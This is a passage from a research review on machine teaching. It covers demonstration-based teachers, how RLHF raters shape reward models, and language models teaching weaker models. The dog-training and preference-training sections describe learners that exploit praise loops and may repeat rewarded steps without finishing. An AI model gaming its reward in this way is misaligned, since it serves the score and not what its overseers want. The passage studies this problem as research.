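A teacher who can watch the learner may notice these errors. The easiest case is the learner with a single weight. If the teacher sees the weight land on 3 instead of 1, they can work out that the learning rate is three times what they thought. They then choose x = 1.83, which takes the weight exactly to its target. One observation is enough to correct the error because only one number was wrong and the teacher could read the learner's state directly.

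*Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied this idea to demonstrations. After each demonstration, the learner compares the features of the behavior it saw with the features of what it would have done from the same starting point, then slightly adjusts its reward weights. The researchers built two teachers for this learner.

Their omniscient teacher knows the learner's weights and update rule. At every step, it picks the starting point and demonstration that leave the weights closest to the target, much as Liu and colleagues' teacher did with single examples. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable gap in reward. This holds if the learner can represent a good enough reward function and the available demonstrations can always push its weights in roughly the right direction.

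The black-box teacher does not know the learner's weights or update rule. It regularly tests the learner by having it perform the task from every starting point, then demonstrates the task from the starting point where the learner's total reward differs most from the teacher's.

The experiment used a simulated car on 40 short roads of eight types. The learner could already avoid other cars and stones, but not grass, pedestrians or a lane reserved for shared cars. The omniscient teacher brought the learner's weights to the target fastest, and the black-box teacher was still clearly faster than a teacher that picked demonstrations at random. On roads with the reserved lane, the black-box teacher closed the gap in reward sooner than the omniscient one, because it targeted the largest gap in reward rather than the weights. The paper shows these gains in charts and doesn't give a speedup factor.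 The black-box teacher also got to observe 200 test drives after every five demonstrations, five on each of the 40 roads.

In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023), the teacher can give the learner only one test drive per demonstration. It chooses the road where its current model of the learner might be most wrong, then updates the model from the drive. Next, it gives the demonstration with the highest ratio of an expert's probability of driving that way to the learner's. The teacher doesn't know how the learner updates, but assumes that both use the same features.

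On a similar set of 40 roads, Zayanov and colleagues counted how many demonstrations each teacher needed to bring the learner's policy loss down to three levels, averaged over 16 runs:

| Teacher | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the learner and demonstrates at random | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| One test drive each time, on a random road | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| One test drive each time, on a chosen road | 8 | 19 | 46 |
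| Same, but assumes that the learner never changes | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Knows the learner's policy exactly | 5 | 11 | 27 |

Teaching was 3.2 to 3.6 times as fast when the teacher knew the learner's policy exactly as when it ignored the learner, and about twice as fast with one well-chosen test drive per demonstration. Choosing the road for the test drive helped most early on, and by the strictest level it saved only three demonstrations.

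The saving depends on how much effort a test drive takes. If it takes as much as a demonstration, the teacher with limited feedback needs 92 drives in all to reach the strictest level, compared with 96 for the teacher who ignores the learner. At the middle level it needs slightly more, 38 compared with 36. When a person teaches a machine, though, the machine does the test drives, perhaps in simulation, and the person's time goes into the demonstrations.

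### When watching doesn't help

The teacher that assumed an unchanging learner also observed the learner, but still did worse than random teaching at every level in the table. It used standard methods that treat all the test drives as the work of one fixed driver. It performed well in the first six rounds, but after that it kept attributing habits to the learner that its own lessons had already corrected. The successful version gives each test drive 40 per cent of the weight of the one after it, so old mistakes soon have little effect.

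*Interactive Teaching Algorithms* has another case where random demonstrations work better. The researchers changed the reward so that driving in the reserved lane was good, unless police were present, in which case the driver lost five points. A learner that adds up a fixed weight for each feature can't represent a penalty that applies only when two features occur together. The black-box teacher kept demonstrating roads with police because the learner kept failing on them, but the learner made no progress. A random teacher's learner didn't improve on those roads either, but it was also taught the other roads and ended up better overall. With a learner that could represent the combination, the black-box teacher was again much faster than the random one.

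That teacher correctly found where the learner was failing, but it mistook a gap in what the learner could represent for a lack of practice. A teacher can't distinguish the two from test drives alone, but it could at least notice that repeated lessons had changed nothing, and then move on or try to teach a new feature.

SCOT, the set cover method, doesn't observe the learner. Zayanov and colleagues left it out of their comparison because Yengera and colleagues had found in 2021 that it did no better than random demonstrations in this driving task. SCOT picks a set of demonstrations that would be enough for a learner that draws every available conclusion at once, but it doesn't choose the order in which to show them. The order may matter a great deal to a learner that takes one small step per demonstration. SCOT's large savings on the grids in earlier experiments therefore don't carry over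 to every learner.

Zayanov and colleagues also describe a cleaner test by Melo, Guerra and Lopes, in which a learner estimates an average from the numbers it receives. A teacher who knows how the learner calculates can teach the average with a single number. If the teacher has wrong assumptions and can't question the learner, the learner's estimate converges to the right average only as the number of examples grows without limit. Letting that teacher ask for the learner's current estimate speeds up the teaching considerably, even when the answers are noisy.

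Programs like these are designed to look for specific things in a learner's answers, but people often don't know what to look for. Aboody and colleagues cite a study by Chi and colleagues in which college students tutored 13- and 14-year-olds on how blood circulates, in sessions of up to two hours. The tutors could ask as many questions as they liked, but they missed some of the pupils' misconceptions and tended to finish the session overestimating what the pupils knew.

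## Can the people who rate AI models act as teachers?

People can also show a machine what they want by judging its output. In a popular way of fine-tuning language models, a rater reads a prompt with two answers and says which is better. A program learns a reward function from many such judgements, and developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or preference training.

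The tutors Chi and colleagues studied could at least question their pupils, but a rater may see only a pair of answers and may never work with the model again.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The learned reward function, or reward model, gives every answer a score. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, describe the standard way to learn it, which assumes noisily rational choice:

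P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(score of A) ÷ (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters pick A over B three times out of four, the best fit scores A higher than B by ln 3, or about 1.1 points.

This formula makes the reward model a literal learner, because it assumes that raters' choices depend only on the two scores and chance, not on what raters want the model to learn. It also assumes that all raters share one reward function. As a result, one hesitant rater who picks A three times in four produces the same scores as four firm raters, three who always pick A and one who always picks B.

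A rater's influence on the model varies from pair to pair. When a single comparison updates the two scores, it pushes on the gap between them in proportion to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The push is therefore 19 times as strong when that probability was 5 per cent as when it was 95 per cent (0.95 against 0.05). A teacher would look for pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

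But raters usually don't choose the pairs they compare. Zhu and colleagues' honest teacher works by choosing which examples to show, whereas a rater controls only the labels, so an honest rater can do almost no teaching. To do more, the rater would have to give an answer they don't believe, in the hope that it has a better effect on the model.

### What a rater would need in order to teach

To teach through ratings, a person would need:

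- sight of how the learner behaves now, to find its mistakes
- some idea of how a rating will change that behaviour
- later contact with the learner, to find out whether the lesson worked

In Zayanov and colleagues' driving task, observing the learner roughly halved the number of demonstrations needed, but the teacher was a program designed to use those observations.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of collecting ratings for language models as information gathering, in which people see a prompt and state their preferences over two or more responses. Most of this training concerns single responses, and as far as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues know, developers have not yet widely built multi-turn conversations into it. Peng and colleagues likewise describe comparisons as offline input, which people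 supply without the learner responding.

Laboratory studies have given teachers more contact with the learner. In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (2014), Cakmak and Thomaz let people test the learner whenever they liked. In Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz's *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, a robot used gestures to ask its teacher about a demonstration, on the theory that its questions would show where it was unsure.

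| What the rater needs | One-off rating | Continuing relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of current behaviour | A few answers to one prompt | Many attempts, and tests the rater can set |
| An idea of what a rating changes | Nothing in the task shows it | Behaviour before and after each rating |
| Later contact with the result | None through the task | The next session |

People who keep rating the same model can learn how their feedback works, but they may still draw the wrong conclusion from what they see.

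### Praise as a message

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked people to train virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid. A dog started in the bottom left corner and had to reach a house in the top right by following a path up the left side and along the top. A garden covered the other four tiles. After each move, people chose feedback on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

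A dog can take a treat as a sign that its last move was right, or it can look for the behaviour that brings the most treats. Suppose the owner gives half a treat for every step onto a path tile and a whole treat for entering the house, which ends the session. A dog that goes straight home over three path tiles collects 2.5 treats. A dog that paces back and forth on the path collects 3 in six steps and can keep collecting for as long as the session lasts. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle. An owner who meant the treats as incentives would have to remove the cycle, but might not notice it if the treats were only meant to tell the dog which moves were right.

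In the first experiment, 39 people judged single moves by 24 different dogs, which together covered every possible move on the grid. Thirty-six of the people gave feedback that would earn a dog a net reward for walking in at least one loop. For loops that passed through the garden, the researchers used each person's own view of how much praise would make up for a scolding. One six-step loop earned 1.20 on average, although it took the dog through the garden and back to the start.

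Two strategies were common. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden. In a repeat with 80 people, the type of feedback made no detectable difference. Of the 40 who could use shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, 36 created such loops, as did 35 of the 40 who could only scold and praise.

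Teachers might start with generous praise and withdraw it once the dog has learned. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed people one dog that improved over several days. Rewards for the steps along the path fell, but they were still clearly above zero after the dog had done the task perfectly for seven days. By then, the six-step loop no longer produced a detectable net reward.

This dog's improvement was programmed in advance, so feedback had no effect on it. Yet all 37 people in the first version of the experiment rated their training above the middle of a seven-point scale. Their judgements of how well the dog was doing closely followed its true ability, with an average correlation of 0.95, but their judgements of how much it had improved since the day before were much less accurate, at 0.44. Working with the dog did not show people that their feedback was not changing it.

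The last three experiments, with 180 people each, used learners that did respond to feedback. Two of the six learning programs treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted, and the other four treated it as a reward to maximise. Each person had ten days to train one learner. People generally taught all six programs to stay on the path, but they had much more success getting the first two to go into the house. The other four tended to stay outside and exploit the praise.

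A simulated teacher succeeded with all six programs by giving a large reward for reaching the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden, so the task itself was teachable. The human teachers watched their learners pace about for days and did not cut the rewards that caused it. In one experiment, they gave slightly larger rewards to the programs that planned ahead, which were especially good at exploiting those rewards. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old boy on his way to the bathroom.

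*Punishment*, a later article, reports a similar attitude. People expected a punishment that imposed no loss on the offender to work as well as one that did, provided it carried a message.

Preference training uses feedback in both ways: the reward model is trained on ratings as evidence of what people want, and the language model is then trained to maximise the reward model's scores. If raters approve of a step because it leads towards the goal, but the reward model scores the step as valuable in itself, the language model may repeat the step and never finish. This problem has much more room to arise in tasks with many steps than in single answers, and training a reward model for such tasks requires an assumption about what raters are approving of.

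### Training raters to match the learner

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make the learner's assumption true by changing how people rate. Their participants compared short segments of a vehicle's driving on a grid. Suppose each move loses 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50, and the goal is four moves away. One vehicle makes two moves towards the goal and scores −2. The other makes two moves away, picks up two coins and scores 0.

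Preference training usually assumes that raters judge by the score so far, a rule known as partial return. Such a rater prefers the second vehicle. A rater who judges the quality of the decisions prefers the first, because it can still finish with 46 points, while the second can reach only 44 if there are no more coins on its way. This rule is called regret because it measures how much each vehicle has lost compared with the best possible driving.

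The researchers tried three ways of influencing raters. They displayed the relevant quantity (partial return or regret) beside each path, trained people to calculate it and use it, or changed only the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table gives the share of choices that agreed with the intended rule, without and with each change.

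| Change | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity displayed | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| New question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the quantity has little practical use, because a designer who could calculate it would already know the reward function. Training raised agreement by 21.8 points for partial return and 6.6 for regret. When people had to apply the training to a new task, the gain was 26.3 points for partial return and disappeared for regret. Those who learned the regret rule found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at applying it. The new question helped only with partial return, by 10.4 points.

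In every row, the judgments of people without special instruction matched regret better than partial return. This fits the dog experiments, where many people praised a move because it was the right one. A learner that adds up approval as if it were points relies on the less accurate description of how people judge.

Closer agreement with the learner's assumption did not always lead to a better reward function. Training people in partial return made their choices more predictable, but the learner still did poorly with them. This is partly because both paths in a pair have the same number of moves, so adding the same amount to the reward for every move usually leaves the comparison unchanged. The learner may therefore be unable to tell whether it is better to finish or to keep driving. Regret training led to better reward functions in the same task. When people moved to the new task, training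 in either rule led to better reward functions, even though agreement with regret had not risen there.

All participants learned a scoring system from the experimenters, so we can't tell from the study whether such training would distort people's own values. There is some reason to worry that it would. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, people trained in partial return gave an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained in regret. Raters who follow a rule they only partly agree with will give consistent data that doesn't reflect what they want.

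### Telling people which examples help

A designer can also leave people's judgements alone and advise them on which examples to choose. In 2012, Cakmak and Lopes turned their algorithm's method of choosing starting cells for demonstrations into instructions for people, and found in a user study that the instructions were useful. The algorithm's large savings over random choice suggest how much there was to gain, but people following instructions may gain less.

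Cakmak and Thomaz extended the idea to concepts. Their instructions depend on the learner but not on what the teacher wants it to learn, so a designer can write them once for each kind of learner. For a rule that requires certain features to be present or absent, the instructions come from an optimal teaching algorithm:

1. Show a case that fits the rule.
2. Show another that fits, with every irrelevant feature reversed.
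3. For each relevant feature, show a case in which only that feature is wrong.

Suppose a rule depends on two of six yes-or-no features. Four chosen examples are enough to identify the rule, because two fitting cases can prove that the other four features are irrelevant and two failing cases can prove that both remaining features are needed. With cases drawn at random, a learner that discards inconsistent rules would need about 19 on average, mainly because only one case in four fits the rule and the learner must see each irrelevant feature vary among the fitting cases.

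Many learners have no known optimal teaching algorithm. For these, Cakmak and Thomaz used the rule of thumb of choosing examples close to the boundary between the two categories. One such learner gives each new case the label of the most similar example it has seen, so it benefits from examples on either side of the boundary. This rule conflicts with how people taught Khan and colleagues' robot.

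Cakmak and Thomaz ran four online experiments in which each participant taught one concept to a virtual learner. Some participants were only asked to teach efficiently, while others also received instructions. Without the instructions, people often failed to find the best examples. Cakmak and Thomaz report that the instructions substantially improved teaching in all three kinds of problem they tried.

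People who rate AI models could use such advice only if they could choose or write the examples. If they are given ready-made pairs, knowing that a borderline case would be more informative doesn't help them.

### Saying what mattered

A rater who is given a pair to compare can still explain their choice. Peng and colleagues asked people to compare mushrooms with six features, including colour, shape and smell, and also to say which features mattered and which mushroom was better on them. The learner treated any feature the rater left out as irrelevant to that choice. It made new comparisons by swapping the values of those features between the two mushrooms and keeping the rater's original preference.

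Suppose two mushrooms differ by one step in colour and one step in smell, and the rater prefers the first. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the learner knows only that

colour weight + smell weight > 0

This leaves half of all possible pairs of weights between −1 and 1. If the rater says that colour was the reason, the learner swaps the smells and adds

colour weight − smell weight > 0

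Both conditions hold only if the colour weight is greater than the absolute value of the smell weight, which is true for a quarter of the possible pairs of weights. The effect grows quickly with the number of features. If the mushrooms differ by one step on all six features and the rater mentions only colour, swapping produces 31 extra comparisons. Together with the original comparison, these rule out all but one in 1,440 of the possible sets of weights.

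The saving depends on raters leaving out a feature only when it doesn't affect their preference. Suppose the true weights are 1 for colour and 0.6 each for smell and shape, and the first mushroom is better by one unit on all three. A rater in a hurry might mention only colour. Swapping smell and shape between the two mushrooms would then turn the first one's advantage of 2.2 points into a disadvantage of 0.2, but the learner would still record a preference for it. As in the example of the walk on the pavement, the learner draws a strong conclusion from something a person did not do.

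In simulations with perfect raters, the combined method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference training to learn an accurate reward function. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. The method also did better when real people described their flight preferences in writing and the language model GPT-4 converted their descriptions into lists of relevant features. Peng and colleagues show these gains in charts but don't give a speed-up factor.

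They then tested the method with 36 people, 12 for each kind of question. Each person answered 30 questions about mushrooms, using reward functions the researchers supplied. The results followed the same pattern as the simulations, again most clearly when few features mattered. People who had to compare the mushrooms on every feature found the task harder and took longer than those who only chose a mushroom. People who described the relevant features showed no detectable increase in time or frustration, though a modest increase could easily go undetected in groups of 12.

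The reward models in these studies were small weighted sums, and swapping features is much harder with text. A designer can swap the colours of two mushrooms, but would have to rewrite two essays to swap their politeness. None of the studies measured raters who model a large language model as it trains, so we can't conclude from them how much such raters would speed up its learning or improve what it learns.

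### When raters pull towards their own view

A rater who understands how the model learns can use that knowledge to steer it toward what they want. Milli and Dragan prove that a teacher who adapts to a literal learner does no worse than one who doesn't, but their proof assumes that the teacher and learner share a payoff. That assumption fails when several raters want different things from the same model, because there is no single payoff they all share.

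Suppose two raters say how much detail a model's answers should contain, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the learner adopts the average. Ana wants 4 and Ben wants 8. If both are honest, the learner adopts 6. If Ana knows that the learner averages their numbers and expects Ben to say 8, she can say 0 and get the 4 she wants. Ben can respond by saying 10, which brings the average to 5. Neither can then get closer to what they want by changing their number.

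The learner now has reports of 0 and 10 from two people who actually wanted 4 and 8. Any two raters would end up giving these same reports if one wanted less than 5 and the other wanted more, so even a pragmatic learner that expected exaggeration could not work out how much detail either person wants.

Comparisons limit exaggeration, since a rater can't say that A is a thousand times better than B, but they don't prevent it. Suppose Ana slightly prefers answer A and would honestly pick it 73 per cent of the time, while Ben would pick B equally often. If both give the same number of ratings, the reward model scores A and B equally. If Ana always picks A despite her doubts, the share of choices for A rises to 63 per cent, and the reward model puts A ahead by 0.55 points.

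Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues from 2024 and 2025 in which annotators changed their answers when they thought a machine would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil norms they wanted the system to have. A changed answer can convey someone's values better than the one they would otherwise give, because a person who would accept an unfair offer may sincerely want a machine to reject it. But a learner that takes every answer literally can't distinguish such an answer from an attempt to outweigh other raters.

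One remedy is to replace the average with the median, the middle report. Suppose a third rater, Cleo, wants 7. With honest reports of 4, 7 and 8, the median is 7. Ana gains nothing by saying 0, because the middle report is still 7. If she says more than 7, she moves the result further from what she wants. With an average, saying 0 would move the result from 6.3 to 5. The median removes the reason to exaggerate, as long as each rater likes a result less the further it is from their favourite.

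Using the median for that protection can leave a large minority with no influence on the result. If 51 raters want 10 and 49 want 0, the median is 10, while the average is 5.1. The simple guarantee also covers only one scale, but answers differ in length, tone and accuracy at once, and how much detail a person wants may depend on how accurate it is.

Other proposals would change how developers collect and interpret ratings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite Buyl and colleagues (2025), who found that annotators have wide discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and often apply them differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite D'Alonzo and colleagues (2026) in support of treating ratings as survey answers, which depend partly on the question and the setting. On that view, a developer should find out what effect raters expect their answers to have, because one rater may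 choose an answer to describe a preference while another chooses the same answer to correct the model.

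## Do language models teach better when they model the pupil?

Language models now do some of the work of human raters. A developer can fine-tune a small model on answers that people have compared, use it to label many more pairs, and train a larger model on those labels. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), such labels have sometimes matched or surpassed human supervision. Language models also write many of the worked solutions from which other models learn to reason, a practice called distillation.

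Unlike most human raters, a language model acting as the teacher can collect as many of the pupil's answers as it needs and test the pupil before and after each lesson. If it has access to the pupil's probabilities, it can also measure how likely the pupil is to produce any given sentence. It could therefore build a detailed model of the learner, but this would speed up value learning only if language models use that knowledge and teach better as a result.

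### Which link to reveal

In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models a task from research on human teachers. A learner walks from the top of a map to the bottom, collecting points at each stop. It knows only some of the links between stops and takes the best route it knows. The teacher sees the whole map and the learner's route, and may reveal one link.

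In an example from the instructions, the learner visits stops worth 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. An unknown link leads from the second of these to a stop worth 3, so revealing it raises the total to 6. The Bayes-optimal teacher works out what the learner is likely to know, given that it chose this route, and reveals the link with the highest expected gain:

expected gain = sum over everything the learner might know of P(it knows this | its route) × (best total with the link − best total without it)

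A simpler rule is to pick the link whose two ends have the highest total value, without considering the learner. In the example, both rules give the same link. Now suppose a stop that the learner did not visit is worth 2 and also links to the stop worth 3. The simple rule gives this new link, because its ends add up to 5 instead of 4. The Bayes-optimal teacher still reveals the original link, because it starts from a place the learner has just reached, while the new link helps only if the learner knows a way to the unvisited stop.

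Harootonian and colleagues ran each language model about 30 to 40 times on 40 maps, without feedback. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most scored close to the Bayes-optimal teacher, and that teacher also described their choices better than the simple rule or any other rule tested. People had split into two groups, one that seemed to reason about the learner and a weaker one that relied on simple rules. A few language models, such as o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, showed a similar mixture.

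The researchers then tried to improve the teaching with prompts. On 15 practice maps, the models in some runs first had to name three links that the learner probably did not know, while in other runs they had to name the three links attached to the largest rewards. The models then taught without these prompts on five test maps where the simple rule gives bad advice. The prompt about unknown links had helped people, and the benefit had lasted into the test. The language models named sensible links, but their later teaching did not reliably improve, and several models taught worse, especially after the prompt about rewards.

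Most of the models had little room to improve, which may explain why the prompt about the learner did not help, but not why some models got worse. Harootonian and colleagues suggest that the models treated the extra step as a separate instruction and did not use its result when they chose a link. They also caution that a close fit to the Bayes-optimal teacher does not prove that a model represents what the learner knows. The model could instead have learned a shortcut for picking good links from routes and rewards. The score is a calculated expectation, so the study does not measure what any learner gained from the teaching.

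### A teacher with a profile of its pupil

A more direct test compares the same teacher with and without a model of the learner. Liu and Wu (2026) ran this test in *Teaching the Harness*, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the teacher and the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the pupil. The pupil worked through a harness, software that gives a model its tools and limits how many steps it may take. The teacher wrote short procedures, called skills, which the harness added to the pupil's instructions. The teacher could not change the pupil's weights.

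The student-aware teacher taught for four rounds and went through the same steps in each:

1. It recorded which practice tasks the pupil failed and wrote down hypotheses about why.
2. It tested the hypotheses with probes, for instance by giving the pupil larger and larger inventories to restock.
3. It wrote up to three skills for the weaknesses it had found.
4. The system ran each skill on one to four other tasks and kept it only if the pupil did better with it than without it.

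The comparison teacher kept no profile and ran no probes, but its skills had to pass the same test. It also read the pupil's failed attempts, so it knew far more about its pupil than a literal teacher would. At the end of each run, the pupil attempted 60 new tasks twice each. The table shows the share it completed.

| Run | No teaching | Teacher without a profile | Teacher with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
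| 1 | 79.2% | 75.8% | 85.8% |
| 2 | 77.5% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 86.7% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 72.5% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| Mean | 75.0% | 81.0% | 86.5% |

The profile and probes added 5.4 percentage points on average, nearly half of the total gain from teaching. They improved the result in every run, but in the third run the difference was only one success in 120 attempts. With only four runs, the average has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

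The advantage was largest where the step limit or the working environment caused the failures. The teacher with a profile did 10.4 points better on inventory tasks and 9.4 on file-handling tasks, but 2.1 points worse on arithmetic. In a run with a weaker pair of models, Qwen3-14B taught Qwen3-8B, which kept running out of steps when it restocked an inventory. Probes showed that the pupil succeeded with two items and failed with five or more, so the teacher with a profile told it to fetch all the stock levels in one query. The teacher without one told it to check the items one by one. The pupil completed 8.3 per cent of the inventory tasks untaught, 91.7 per cent with the first lesson and none with the second.

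Liu and Wu also gave the teacher false profiles of the pupil, which it could not correct. One described DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a leading model for which step limits hardly mattered, and the other described it as a tiny model that needed exhaustive guidance. The system tested each skill before keeping it, and none of the 48 written from these profiles passed. The teaching was therefore wasted, but it did not damage the pupil. The pupil scored 75.0 per cent with the first profile and 79.2 per cent with the second, within the range it reached untaught. Both profiles were extremely wrong, and a mildly wrong one might interfere less with the teaching.

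Each model did worse with skills written for the other, which is further evidence that the lessons fitted a particular pupil. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 93.3 per cent of tasks with the skills written for it and 83.3 per cent with those written for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 93.3 per cent with its own set and 90.0 per cent with DeepSeek's. Both still did better with the other's skills than with none, so much of what the teacher wrote was good general advice.

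It is less clear which part of the learner model matters. Removing either the hypotheses or the probes lowered the pupil's success from 87.5 to 83.3 per cent, but each figure comes from one run. Removing the hypotheses also made the teacher much worse at predicting which tasks the pupil would complete, whereas its predictions stayed accurate without the probes. The probes may have helped it teach by showing at what size a task became too much for the pupil.

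Some pupils gained nothing from a profile. A procedure helps only a pupil that can follow it and still fails often enough to need it. The small Qwen3-1.7B completed 11.7 per cent of tasks whichever teacher it had, and GPT-5.4 Mini rose from 88.9 to 90.6 per cent with either teacher.

### Training a teacher on varied pupils

A developer can also train a teacher to adapt to its pupil without writing down a profile. In *SHERPA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to tutor the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B in mathematics. The teacher's reward was the pupil's accuracy after the conversation minus its accuracy without one.

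Xu and colleagues needed pupils who were helped by different things, but when they prompted a model to act like different students, the pupils responded in much the same way to every style of teaching. They therefore put a filter between teacher and pupil. Each pupil had a hidden preference, such as wanting to see the next sub-goal or to compare two approaches. If the teacher's message did not suit that preference, the filter blocked it and returned a scripted complaint, such as "Tell me the step-by-step plan." The filter also blocked any message that gave away the final answer.

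Training used pupils who had one of three kinds of preference, or none, and testing added pupils with three new kinds. The table shows how often the pupils solved the test problems.

| Teacher | All seven kinds of pupil | The three new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| PedagogicalRL, an earlier training method | 52.7% | 49.1% |
| Trained on pupils without preferences | 52.0% | 48.3% |
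| Trained on varied pupils | 69.0% | 65.1% |

Rewarding the teacher for the pupil's improvement raised accuracy by only 3.4 points when all the training pupils were alike. Training with varied pupils added another 17.0 points. Part of that gain follows from the design, because a teacher that ignores pupils' complaints gets few messages through. But the teacher trained on varied pupils also did better with pupils that had no preference, at 76.2 per cent compared with 63.1 per cent, so it must have learned something about teaching in general as well as how to adapt.

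The pupil took its test on the problem it had just discussed, with the conversation still available to it. The figures therefore measure how well the teacher helped with that problem, and give little evidence of whether the pupil could later solve a different one.

On MathTutorBench, a separate test of tutoring, the teacher's score for the quality of its replies rose from 52.5 to 79.2 per cent after training. Training only on pupils without preferences also raised it, to 73.4 per cent, so the pupils' varied preferences account for only a small part of the gain. The teacher's score for locating a student's mistake fell from 37.1 to 30.3 per cent, and this is the skill a teacher most needs to find out what a particular pupil has misunderstood.

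Xu and colleagues also asked 96 high-school teachers to compare replies from the trained and untrained models. Leaving out ties, the teachers preferred the trained model 79.6 per cent of the time. The replies were to students who had stated how they wanted to be taught, and neither model taught a human student.

### Wording that the pupil already finds probable

The strongest model is often the wrong choice of teacher. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five pupils on mathematical solutions from each of eleven teachers. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 52.0 per cent after learning from Qwen-3-8B, a model of similar size, but only 40.7 per cent after learning from the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

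Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, found a quick way to predict which teacher will suit a pupil. They asked six models to explain what some mathematics problems required, and measured the probability the pupil assigned to the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each explanation. They then fine-tuned the pupil, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on each teacher's solutions to the same 1,000 problems. The more probable a teacher's wording was to the pupil, the better the pupil did after training. Its accuracy ranged from 14.5 per cent with the worst teacher to 43.6 per cent with the best.

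The method matches style more than it models the learner. It measures which phrasing is familiar to the pupil, but it does not predict what the pupil will conclude from a lesson, and the chosen teacher does not adapt its lessons to the pupil. When Jin and colleagues applied the same measure to the opening of the teachers' solutions, it no longer predicted how well the pupil would learn. They argue that choosing familiar reasoning would discard the unexpected steps that a pupil most needs to see. The finding about wording also needs repeating, because it comes from six teachers and one pupil.

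Yang and colleagues' results show the same limit to familiarity. Among six teachers of Qwen-2.5-7B, the one whose solutions were most familiar to it produced a score of 47.6 per cent, and the least familiar produced 42.7 per cent. The best result, 52.0 per cent, came from a teacher in between. They propose choosing solutions by a ratio:

average rank of the tokens ÷ average surprisal of the tokens

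The ratio is a token's rank in the pupil's own list of likely next tokens divided by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. A lower ratio is better. A token that is the pupil's second choice but has a probability of only 5 per cent has a ratio of 2 ÷ 3.0, or 0.67. A first choice with a probability of 60 per cent scores 1.96, because the pupil would probably have written it anyway. A fiftieth choice with a probability of 0.1 per cent scores 7.2, because it is too far from anything the pupil would write. Across the five pupils, the ranking of teachers by this ratio had an average correlation of 0.86 with their ranking by results.

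The ratio comes closer to a learner model, since it estimates what is both new to the pupil and within its reach. Two related methods rely more on familiarity alone. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), the teacher proposes continuations and the pupil repeatedly picks the one to which it assigns the highest probability. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) searches for correct solutions whose every step the pupil could plausibly have written.

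*LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how quickly the pupil's errors on a solution fall during training and chooses solutions that the pupil can learn fast. This estimate predicts how the pupil updates, which a teacher in machine teaching theory needs to know. The paper reports better results than other selection methods across several pupils and reasoning tasks.

### Skills, preferences and values

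All of these studies concern skills or knowledge. The learners had to find a better route, finish tasks within a step limit or solve problems with known answers. The pupils in *SHERPA* did have preferences about how they were taught, and the teacher had to satisfy them. In value learning, however, the learner has to acquire the teacher's preferences.

The nearest work on feedback concerns rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model uses to score another model's answers. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), the evaluator first looks at several answers from the pupil and then writes yes-or-no criteria for telling them apart. If all four of a pupil's answers are clear, a criterion about clarity gives them the same score and the pupil learns nothing from it. A criterion that two of them fail is more useful. Training therefore rewards the evaluator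 for each criterion in proportion to

share of answers that pass × share that fail

which is 0 for the first criterion and 1/4 for the second. A criterion could also split the answers on something irrelevant, so a second reward checks that the criteria put another set of answers in an order already known to be right.

With this method, an evaluator with 8 billion weights trained pupils better than either a reward model with 70 billion weights or fixed rubrics from a generator with 235 billion. Evaluators that kept adapting as the pupil improved also gave better feedback than those that had stopped adapting. But the evaluator adapts to the pupil's current answers and does not predict how a score will change the pupil. It also aims to improve answers in general, rather than to represent a particular person's values more accurately.

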